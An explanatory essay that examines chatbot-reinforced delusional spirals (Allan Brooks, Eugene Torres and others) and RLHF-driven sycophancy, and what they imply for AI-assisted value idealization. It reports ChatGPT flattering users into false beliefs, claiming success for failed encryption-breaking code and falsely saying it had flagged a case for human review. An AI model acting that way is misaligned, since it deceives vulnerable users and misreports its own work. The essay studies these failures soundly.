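# What chatbot-reinforced delusions imply for using AI to help people idealize their values

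## Flattering chatbots and idealized values

People often ask for things they would not want if they understood the matter better. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, therefore propose that AI should serve idealized values, meaning what a person would value if better informed and after more or better reflection. Working out these values is called value idealization. One way to attempt it is AI-assisted reflection, in which a person examines their beliefs and values with an AI system as partner or guide. In 2025 a number of people did something like this without planning to. They talked at great length with a chatbot, often about the nature of reality or their own place in it, and became certain of things that were false. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases, including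 that of Allan Brooks, who became convinced over three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. The difficulty for the proposals is how to distinguish a person who has finished reflecting from one who no longer takes objections into account.

### How approval becomes flattery

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, led a study of 17 of the reported cases. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, he described the effect of the chatbots' replies as "a sort of echo chamber for one". The effect comes from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Agreement is a problem only when the user's claim needed correcting. This problem comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a three-step procedure companies use to train chatbots on human approval.

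First, people rate answers. Typically a rater sees one question with two answers and picks the better. Second, a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. It gives each answer a score *r*, and on the usual assumption the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means A wins about 73% of the time. Third, the company trains the chatbot to score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is the old one multiplied by e^(βr), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A larger β gives the scores more influence over the new probabilities.

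*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what this does when the user's message contains a mistake. As a made-up example, suppose the starting model goes along with the mistake in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and every agreeing answer scores one point above every correcting one. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the share of agreeing answers to 54%. With β at 2, the share reaches 76%. If the correcting answers score higher, the same training makes the model more truthful. If the starting model almost never goes along with the mistake, training increases agreement only slightly.

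Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or misplaced doubt, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models scored the correcting answers higher on average for most questions, but scored the agreeing answers higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them. When the researchers generated several answers and kept only the one with the highest score, agreement with the user's error became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the rest.

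Raters don't have to share a particular opinion for this to happen. If they prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly even from comparisons drawn evenly from both sides of a dispute. Raters may prefer the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also grades the answer.

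A thumbs-up from a chatbot's user is a grade of that kind. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, whose training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it liked it.

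Human approval is probably not the whole explanation, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three large collections of human comparisons. Raters favoured the more validating answer by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. This preference was often largest where the user had a point and agreement was warranted. It was also stronger where the user had shown little openness to disagreement, and those users most need a chatbot that will disagree anyway.

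Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of pressure on models to agree inappropriately. The first is the AI judge that developers now often use to grade a model's answers in training. When the judge's instructions stressed values like supportiveness and empathy, a small model trained on its grades agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with those values played down. The second, personal information, had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even when the details were someone else's, whereas long impersonal text lowered it slightly. This matters for AI-assisted reflection, which is hard to do without personal detail.

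### Delusion and "AI psychosis"

Psychiatrists' working definition of a delusion, according to Chen-MacLean and Ruble's *Delusions*, is a fixed, false and idiosyncratic belief. "Fixed" means that the patient is certain and that no argument persuades him otherwise. "Idiosyncratic" means that the belief is peculiar to the patient, which excludes the shared doctrines of a religion or culture. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, has a similar definition but adds that a false belief involving a value judgment counts as a delusion only when the judgment is so extreme as to "defy credibility". Most changes in a person's values, however strangely they came about, would therefore fall outside the definition.

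Critics have found fault with nearly every part of the manual's wording. A belief formed and kept in a delusional way might happen to be true. Some delusions can't be tested in practice, so it is unclear what "proof" the patient is resisting. Patients are also not the only people who resist evidence. The encyclopedia's entry compares delusions with conspiracy theories, whose adherents are also quick to dismiss evidence against them.

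The press has called the chatbot cases "AI psychosis". But psychosis is a syndrome that typically includes hallucinations and disorganized thought as well as delusions. Morrin's team found clear signs of delusions in its 17 cases, but not of hallucinations or disorganized thought. Olisaeloka and colleagues use the label provisionally and note that it matches no existing diagnostic category. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, read the news and expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he objected that people apply the label whenever AI is involved. It then covers both a healthy person in whom a chatbot triggers a first illness, which he thinks is very rare, and a person already developing schizophrenia who would probably have fallen ill without the chatbot but comes to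 believe it has supernatural powers.

"Delusional spiral" is a more careful term. It means that a person grows more confident in a false belief as the replies in a conversation reinforce it, and it leaves open whether the person is ill.

### From a box of diamonds to a better self

The best-known scheme for value idealization is much older than these chatbots. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal the builders of an extremely powerful AI should give it. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Fred wants box B in the sense that Yudkowsky calls volition.

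Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they hope to be, and had grown up further together. It would act on the wishes these extrapolated people shared and leave the options open where they disagreed.

The scheme ranges from correcting a factual mistake to completely remaking a person's outlook. Yudkowsky measured this range by "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The diamond example involves a short distance, since Fred would accept the correction as soon as he heard it. In a more distant example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred, and Fred himself believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred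 would be horrified by the plan, but it might take a long argument to make the present Fred see this. The most distant wishes would be incomprehensible to the present person, and for these Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolated selves to have a strong power to veto and only a weak one to command. Philosophers disagree about whether a better-informed self has any authority over the actual one. Yudkowsky himself was cautious about cases where one human helps another, and thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision.

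The AI in this scheme makes predictions about people and does not try to persuade them. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI that argued with people about their values would do harm, because people ought to invent their own philosophies. AI-assisted reflection has the same aim but works through conversation, which is what went wrong in the 2025 cases. Yudkowsky also required that the AI not extrapolate the person someone would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people normally grow by dealing with other people. This condition bears directly on the 2025 cases, because someone who discusses his ideas only with an agreeable chatbot is in a similar position.

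### When to stop

Idealization could go on forever, so it needs a stopping criterion. An obvious candidate is reflective stability, the state in which further reflection, by the person's own standards, would leave their values unchanged. Yudkowsky describes this as a procedure. A person asks what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, lets the resulting self ask again, and repeats this until the answers stop changing. The question is about knowing more and thinking faster because asking what a wiser self would count as wisdom presupposes the answer.

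Let V be a person's values, together with the beliefs they rest on, and let R(V) be what V becomes after one round of reflection by its own standards. The procedure runs through V, R(V), R(R(V)) and so on, and stops when it reaches a fixed point, a V* for which R(V*) = V*. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) likens this repeated reflection to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments to one another until they fit.

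The criterion is appealing because nobody has to know the right values in advance or impose them from outside. But satisfying the equation shows only that revision has stopped. The same procedure can have several fixed points, and which one it reaches may depend on where it starts. Yudkowsky recognized a version of this when he allowed that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different "self-consistent attractors". He accepted this as long as the result was a good world to live in, but unsatisfactory starting points can also lead to attractors.

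Self-sealing beliefs are the troublesome case. A belief of this kind treats every objection as irrelevant or as further confirmation. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, found an everyday example among posts on the discussion site Reddit. A user described a cousin's former partner, who was fighting for custody in a divorce. He had not won on a single point, yet he went on spending money on the case, because he believed that everyone was biased against him. (The user was almost certain that a chatbot was advising him. That was a guess, and the belief would work the same way without one.)

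Another adverse ruling would not help this man tell whether his case is weak or whether it is strong and the judge is biased, because he should expect to lose either way. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and here a loss is about equally likely under both. If he thinks bias makes a loss more certain than a weak case would, each loss makes him more confident that the judge is biased. Once he has decided that his lawyer is also against him, the lawyer's advice to settle doesn't help him either, since he would expect that advice whether his case was weak or strong.

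He also passes the stability test, because another round of reflection by his own standards would not change his mind. With more time and a quicker mind, he would list more slights. He discounts what biased people say, which is a good standard. His determination to fight on is closer to a value than to a belief, but it depends on his belief and is just as stable.

Yudkowsky considered a stubborn Fred, who will not entertain the possibility that the diamond is in box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would be indignant to find box A empty. He called this Fred's volition "muddled", and a muddled wish receives less weight. Fred's indignation reveals the muddle, but the man in the custody battle has an explanation ready whenever events contradict his beliefs. Perhaps he would think differently if he really knew the judges' minds, in which case his values have not been idealized.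 But then someone else has to decide which facts he is missing, and his own standards no longer settle when to stop idealizing.

The litigant has reached a spurious fixed point, a set of beliefs or values that is stable because reflection has closed, not because it has gone well. Reflection closes when a person stops revising them because objections no longer reach him or no longer count with him. A sycophantic chatbot makes this easier because it raises few objections and helps explain away other people's. A person can also stop revising because the objections have been answered. Another litigant might take his lawyer's doubts to a second lawyer with no stake in the case, learn that the first had misread the law, and return to court just as determined. Both men would say that more reflection would not change their minds.

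## What happened in the reported cases

Much of what the public knows about delusional spirals comes from people who shared their chat histories. Allan Brooks, the man with the mathematical formula, gave The New York Times everything he and ChatGPT had written to each other, which came to 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT. The newspaper's investigation, which DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, is an unusually full account. The reporters read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI systems to summarize the chats day by day, and wrote code to check the numbers.

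### Allan Brooks

Brooks was 47, a corporate recruiter who lived on the outskirts of Toronto and had no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025 his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about memorizing 300 digits of pi, and Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. The conversation drifted to number theory and physics. Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where fairly straightforward and accurate answers gave way to flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update to GPT-4o, so the update can't account for the change.

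Brooks had doubts from the start. He hadn't finished high school, and around midnight, eight hours after his first question, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks later told NPR that ChatGPT had also said his lack of schooling was an advantage because it gave him a unique perspective (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, Michigan Public, 2026).

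Over the next days, Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory called Chronoarithmics, in which numbers "emerge" over time instead of staying fixed. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends had joked he would one day have. He wanted proof of the theory, so ChatGPT at first wrote real programs that were supposed to use it to break standard encryption. When the programs made little progress, ChatGPT reported success anyway, and Brooks didn't have the expertise to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the Times, said it mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

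Brooks believed that the encryption protecting the world's payments had failed, so he sent warnings drafted by ChatGPT to computer security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. The only reply came from a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because the findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. Given this explanation, Brooks could no longer use the experts' silence to judge whether he was wrong, just as the litigant could no longer use his defeats in court.

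The people closest to Brooks did little to check his belief either. His best friend, Louis, responded to an early screenshot by saying Brooks might be onto something, and several friends got excited too, though they also worried. Brooks skipped meals and slept little, and spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him that the discovery was real.

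The experts' silence still bothered Brooks. He asked ChatGPT again whether the whole thing might be a hallucination, and it replied that the work was sound. He then described the theory and its supposed powers to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance of the theory being true at close to zero. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it conceded that none of it was real.

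Clinicians disagree about what happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist he began to see in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither examined him while he believed in the theory, since Vasan worked from a transcript and the therapist first saw him more than a month after he had stopped believing in it.

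### What Adler found in the transcript

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had worked at the company for four years, went through the same million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) starts at the end of the conversation, when Brooks had stopped believing in the discovery and wanted to protect other users. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about this immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks was suspicious and pressed it. ChatGPT said that his expressions of distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked about the report a few hours later, ChatGPT said that several critical flags had been submitted and that the session was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

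ChatGPT could not start a human review. Adler knew how the systems worked, but he found the replies so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained this ability since he left. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the company told him the chatbot had not.

For three weeks ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks that he had made a great discovery. Now that he believed the opposite, it agreed that he was the victim of a serious failure and told him what a victim would want to hear. A chatbot's admission that it was wrong is therefore poor evidence that it has become reliable, because the chatbot may only be agreeing with the user's new opinion.

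Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, which OpenAI had developed in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness, as Landymore reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. The first figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, since a chatbot that helps someone with recipes will also agree with him most of the time. Ordinary helpfulness is a less likely explanation for the second. Adler complained that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to anything that would act on it.

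OpenAI's support team also responded poorly at first. Brooks wrote to them about severe psychological harm and received advice on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A support agent acknowledged a "critical failure" in the safeguards only after more generic replies. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

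### Three other cases

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, realized that ChatGPT was flattering him but still believed the next story it told him. The New York Times described his case in *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), and he gave the newspaper's reporter his transcript, which ran to more than 2,000 pages for a single week. In May 2025, after a difficult breakup, he brought up the theory that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT asked whether he had ever noticed reality glitch. He replied that he hadn't really, but that he felt something about the world was wrong. ChatGPT soon told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. He said he chatted for up to 16 hours a day. He also changed the drugs he was taking and cut ties with his friends and family on the chatbot's advice.

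About five days in, Torres wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then deleted itself. ChatGPT attributed the message to a panicked "Pattern", so a warning that might have stopped him became another sign that he was on the right track.

Torres became suspicious when his 20-dollar ChatGPT subscription was due and the chatbot's suggestions for raising the money failed. He told it to stop "gassing me up" and tell him the truth. It answered that it had set out to break him and had done the same to 12 other people, and that he was the first to survive and demand reform. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that this was still sycophancy. Torres had challenged the flattery, and the answer gave him an even grander role. When the report appeared in June, he was still using ChatGPT, which he now believed was a sentient being whose morality he had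 to protect from OpenAI.

The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected that the report offered plenty of evidence that ChatGPT reinforced Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. He was right that the transcript can't establish the cause. It shows that Torres already felt something was wrong with the world and that ChatGPT built on that feeling, but it doesn't show what he would have believed without the chatbot.

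In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe the second case, a 26-year-old patient, "Ms. A", whom they treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They reviewed her chat logs as well as her symptoms. She was a medical professional who understood how language models work. She had never had psychosis or mania, though she was short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked GPT-4o whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

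ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her real brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But she kept pressing it to "unlock" information about him, and it produced a long list of traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

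Her delusions came back three months later. She had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, slept badly on a trip and gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate", which suggests she had partly steered the earlier conversations herself. This time she also believed that ChatGPT was trying to take over her phone. Pierre and colleagues could observe her illness and recovery directly, which journalists couldn't do for Brooks or Torres. But so much had changed at once before the relapse that nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed.

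The New York Times reported that Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March 2025 he began writing a novel with its help, and their conversations came to center on AI sentience and an AI entity called Juliet, with whom he fell in love. In April he told his father that OpenAI had killed her. He asked ChatGPT for personal information about the company's executives and threatened bloodshed. When his father told him that the AI was an echo chamber and that its output had no basis in fact, Taylor hit him. His father called the police, and Taylor died that day in a confrontation with them.

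Taylor's words to ChatGPT come from transcripts, and much of the rest of the account comes from his father. Nolan, drawing on reporting in Rolling Stone, writes that ChatGPT's first replies to Taylor's threats appeared to encourage his anger, but that its safety filters later took effect and it urged him to seek help. Taylor's father contradicted him in person, which made no difference, whereas Brooks had looked for someone qualified to contradict him and found almost no one.

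### Counts and lawsuits

The Human Line Project, a support group, has the largest collection of cases. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, founded it after a relative was hospitalized believing that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and asked people to fill in a form. About ten responses came in the first week, and six of them reported a death or a hospital stay. By 2026 the group had gathered 414 cases in 31 countries, according to Hiru News. Researchers from MIT and the University of Washington had earlier cited nearly 300 cases and at least 14 deaths, as The Decoder reported in *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*.

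The Logic describes the first responses to Brisson as claims, which is the right word because the collection began with an online form. The collection shows that there are more such cases than the few famous ones, but it can't establish how common they are. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, but this doesn't establish whether the chatbot had anything to do with those signs.

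On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three concern people who suffered delusions and survived, according to Daily Citizen's *Seven New Lawsuits Against ChatGPT Parent Company Highlight Disturbing Trends*. Brooks is one of the surviving plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

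Complaints of this kind quote chat logs, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the quotations. The claim that OpenAI knew of the danger is an allegation, whereas anyone with the export of Brooks's chats can confirm that he asked for a reality check 50 times.

### Nineteen chat logs

Moore, who had commented on Torres's transcript, later led a more systematic study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the chat histories of 19 users who, by their own or their relatives' account, had suffered psychological harm. These contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient or a user's expression of suicidal thoughts. They then had a language model,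 Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each message together with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at more than 80% in their introduction, and at more than 70% beside a chart that averages over participants. Their definition is broad, however. Six codes count as sycophancy, and one of them covers replies that restate what the user has said, which a good listener also does. That code applied to 36.3% of chatbot messages.

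The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or his ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that the shift he had just described was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and the users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but these are still correlations. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are deeply absorbed may both talk longer and become romantic.

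One participant in the study died by suicide. Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, and in 56.4% of these cases the chatbot discouraged the thoughts or pointed to outside help. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. Moore and colleagues say in one place that the chatbot encouraged a third of these, and in another that it encouraged 17%.

These percentages don't describe chatbot users in general. The participants volunteered, or came through the Human Line Project, because something had gone wrong. Some had already told their stories to the press, so the study overlaps with the news reports and can't independently confirm them. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study had no comparison group of people who had talked to a chatbot just as long without coming to harm, so we can't tell whether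 the grand praise is specific to these conversations or common in long ones. The researchers warn against using their codes to tell delusional chats from others.

The labelling adds another uncertainty. The team checked 560 of the model's judgments against the majority view of three human raters and found that they matched 77.9% of the time. This gives a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.613. The model made 116 false alarms and missed only eight messages that the raters would have counted, so the true shares may well be lower than the published ones. For suicidal and violent thoughts, the researchers avoided this problem by reading every flagged message themselves. They kept 82 of the 133 messages that the model had flagged as violent.

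### How the spirals developed, and how users tried to check

The cases differ, but they follow a similar course. They usually start with something ordinary. Brooks wanted to understand pi, Taylor was writing a novel, and one of Moore's participants had asked for career advice. "Taka", a neurologist in Japan whose case Hiru News describes, was discussing his work. As Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarized the findings of Moore's team, the user then offers an unusual idea, and the chatbot affirms it, helps develop it, and keeps replying warmly, without the resistance a friend or therapist would offer. Before long, the idea gives the user a special role. Taka came to believe that he had invented a groundbreaking medical app, and about two months after he started, he believed that he could read minds.

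In many cases the conversation also gives the person a reason to discount anything from outside it. Brooks's reason was surveillance, and Torres's was the Pattern. Another of Moore's participants showed the chatbot articles and comments from people he knew that contradicted what it was telling him. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded him that he was in danger because he had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. Not everyone goes through every stage. Ms. A went from her first questions to hospital within days, without needing a conspiracy to explain anything away.

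Several of these people repeatedly asked whether they were mistaken. ChatGPT told Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, that she had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives and would finally be with him in this one. She says in OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) that she repeatedly asked whether this was real, and the chatbot never backed down. She went to the beach one evening to meet this person, but nobody came, as CBS News reported in *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, told ChatGPT that he was worried he was delusional, but it persisted, according to the logs described in Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

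Jacob Irwin, who believed he had made a breakthrough in faster-than-light travel, told ChatGPT he hoped he wasn't crazy. According to Futurism, it replied, "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'" By that reasoning, asking the question was enough to prove he was sane. He later told ChatGPT that he wasn't eating or sleeping and asked whether he was unwell, and it said no.

Brooks put all of these questions to the system whose reliability was in doubt. If a chatbot reassures its user whether or not he is right, its answers are uninformative even if he asks 50 times, but he can easily mistake them for 50 successful tests. From his own point of view, Brooks was doing what a careful person does, and someone who counted only how often he questioned himself would have judged his reflection unusually thorough.

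People who came out of their delusions usually did so because of something outside the conversation. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) reports that Thomas, who said the AI had "inflated" a delusional state brought on by stress, began to disentangle himself on a night when he was stranded and sleeping rough. James, a man in upstate New York, had spent $900 on a computer system to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He still believed in the rescue when he came across the newspaper's story about Brooks, and he told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that he recognized himself a few paragraphs in. The article was written without knowledge of James or his project, so it could not have been tailored to either.

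An independent check is a source whose answer does not depend on what the user already believes or has said. Gemini came close to being one for Brooks, since it saw his theory only as a finished story in a first message. To test how much this mattered, the Times reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from various points in Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, each with fewer than 20 messages, and had each model write the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever the excerpt came from. In reply to a message in which Brooks said he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

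## The view that AI would close reflection

Brooks's theory was about numbers, so a mathematician could have told him it was wrong. Someone who has reached a mistaken conclusion about what matters in life has no comparable expert to ask. On the most pessimistic reading of the 2025 cases, AI-assisted reflection would make people surer of their values without making those values better considered, as ChatGPT did with Brooks's beliefs.

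### The argument from endorsement

The case for this view has four steps:

1. A person who reflects with an AI system lets it decide which considerations come up.
2. Companies train such systems to give answers that people approve of.
3. Value idealization also relies on approval, because it stops when people endorse their values and would go on endorsing them after more reflection.
4. The system can therefore lead people to values that pass the test although nobody has really examined them.

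The argument is a reconstruction, but parts of it come from existing work. Shapira and colleagues worked out how training on approval can favour agreement, and OpenAI's use of a thumbs-up signal is an example of such training. The reliance on endorsement follows from using reflective stability as the stopping criterion, as Yudkowsky's procedure does. The claim about who decides what comes up is an inference from how these conversations work. The conclusion is also an inference, though the computer engineer Wei Dai has argued for something close to it.

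A chatbot that controls which considerations come up can change people's minds without saying anything false. Suppose a woman is thinking about how much she owes her ageing father, and she seems inclined to say not much. A chatbot that has learned to please might give her eight good points about living her own life and one weak point about gratitude. Every sentence could be true, so checking the facts wouldn't reveal the bias, and she would feel that she had considered both sides. She can still ask for the best case against her view, or talk to her brother, so the chatbot's control is only partial.

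If she then endorses her conclusion, how much we learn from that depends on how often people endorse conclusions they haven't examined. To use made-up numbers, say that 90% of people with well-examined values still endorse them on further reflection, as do 30% of people with unexamined values. If the two groups are the same size, an endorsement raises the chance that someone's values are well examined from 50% to 75%. But if an agreeable assistant helps unexamined values survive reflection, and so raises the 30% to 80%, an endorsement raises that chance only to about 53%.

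There is a gap in the argument, however. Raters approve of an answer as soon as they have read it, whereas idealization asks whether a person would still approve after further reflection. Flattery that pleases someone tonight may embarrass him next month. The gap closes only if the same assistant takes part in the further reflection as well. Let R_A(V) be what a person's values V become after a round of reflection with assistant A. The procedure now stops at values for which R_A(V) = V, but these might change after a round with a different assistant or with a friend. If they are stable only because A never raises the objection that would change them, they are a spurious fixed point. (The argument also assumes that chatbots can sway values as well as beliefs, which is a separate empirical question.)

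### How helpful AI could corrupt values

AI-assisted reflection can also go wrong without flattery. In 2018 Wei Dai, who is known for his work in cryptography, argued that AI systems could accidentally corrupt people's values even while trying to help them. Forethought, a research organization concerned with the transition to advanced AI, interviewed him in 2026 about whether people can trust AI to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.

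Dai started from a weakness of machine learning. A program that recognizes images well can fail badly on pictures unlike those in its training data, or on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make it fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human judgments of value to be free of similar weaknesses. He suspected that people judge sensibly only within a small range of situations, and that the limits of that range are unclear.

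Helpful AI could take people outside this range. It could give them power faster than they mature morally, or offer them pleasures that part of them can't resist. When people asked for moral arguments, it could give them ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive. And an AI that tried to learn what people most want might in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values.

This last danger is the most serious for value idealization, and a simple model shows how it arises. Suppose an option's appeal is its real worth plus a random error in the person's judgment. An AI that picks the most appealing of thousands of options will tend to pick one with a large error in its favour. If worth and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, then on average half of the chosen option's apparent advantage is error. This error tends to grow as the AI searches more options, even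 without flattery or deception.

Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation. A manipulator can easily check whether the target now holds the desired view, and AI is good at learning tasks whose results are easy to check. Defence is harder because nobody knows a general way to tell manipulation from useful discussion. People could shut out all outside influence, but Dai thought this would badly damage their moral development. Yudkowsky's objection to extrapolating a person alone in a padded cell rests on the same concern about isolation.

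Other researchers told Dai that the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions are wrong. Human reasoning has, after all, coped with environments very different from those in which it evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that people exploit this in cults and conspiracy theories. The check can also fail in another way, as it did when Brooks took most of his doubts to ChatGPT.

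Another objection is that it is unclear what it means to corrupt someone's values. When a program labels a dog as a cat, the label is wrong because the picture shows a dog. If a person's values determine what is good by her own standards, it is less clear what could make a change in them a mistake. One reply is that a change corrupts her values if it takes them away from what good reflection would have led to. But this reply requires an account of good reflection, which a stopping criterion also needs.

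### Handing philosophy to AI

Dai thinks such an account may take decades to develop. He calls the subject metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, should put more effort into problems of advanced AI other than AI takeover. One of Dai's concerns in reply was that defending people against persuasion by AI might require solving metaphilosophy first. He therefore wants a long pause in AI development, and he feared that a movement devoted to these problems would become overconfident in its solutions and make a pause harder to achieve.

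MacAskill also favours slowing down, but he thinks short delays would bring much of the benefit. If the value of extra time grows logarithmically, stretching the period of fastest progress from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and is far easier. He also wants people to prepare AI systems to work on these problems sooner, and to make sure important decision-makers listen to the results.

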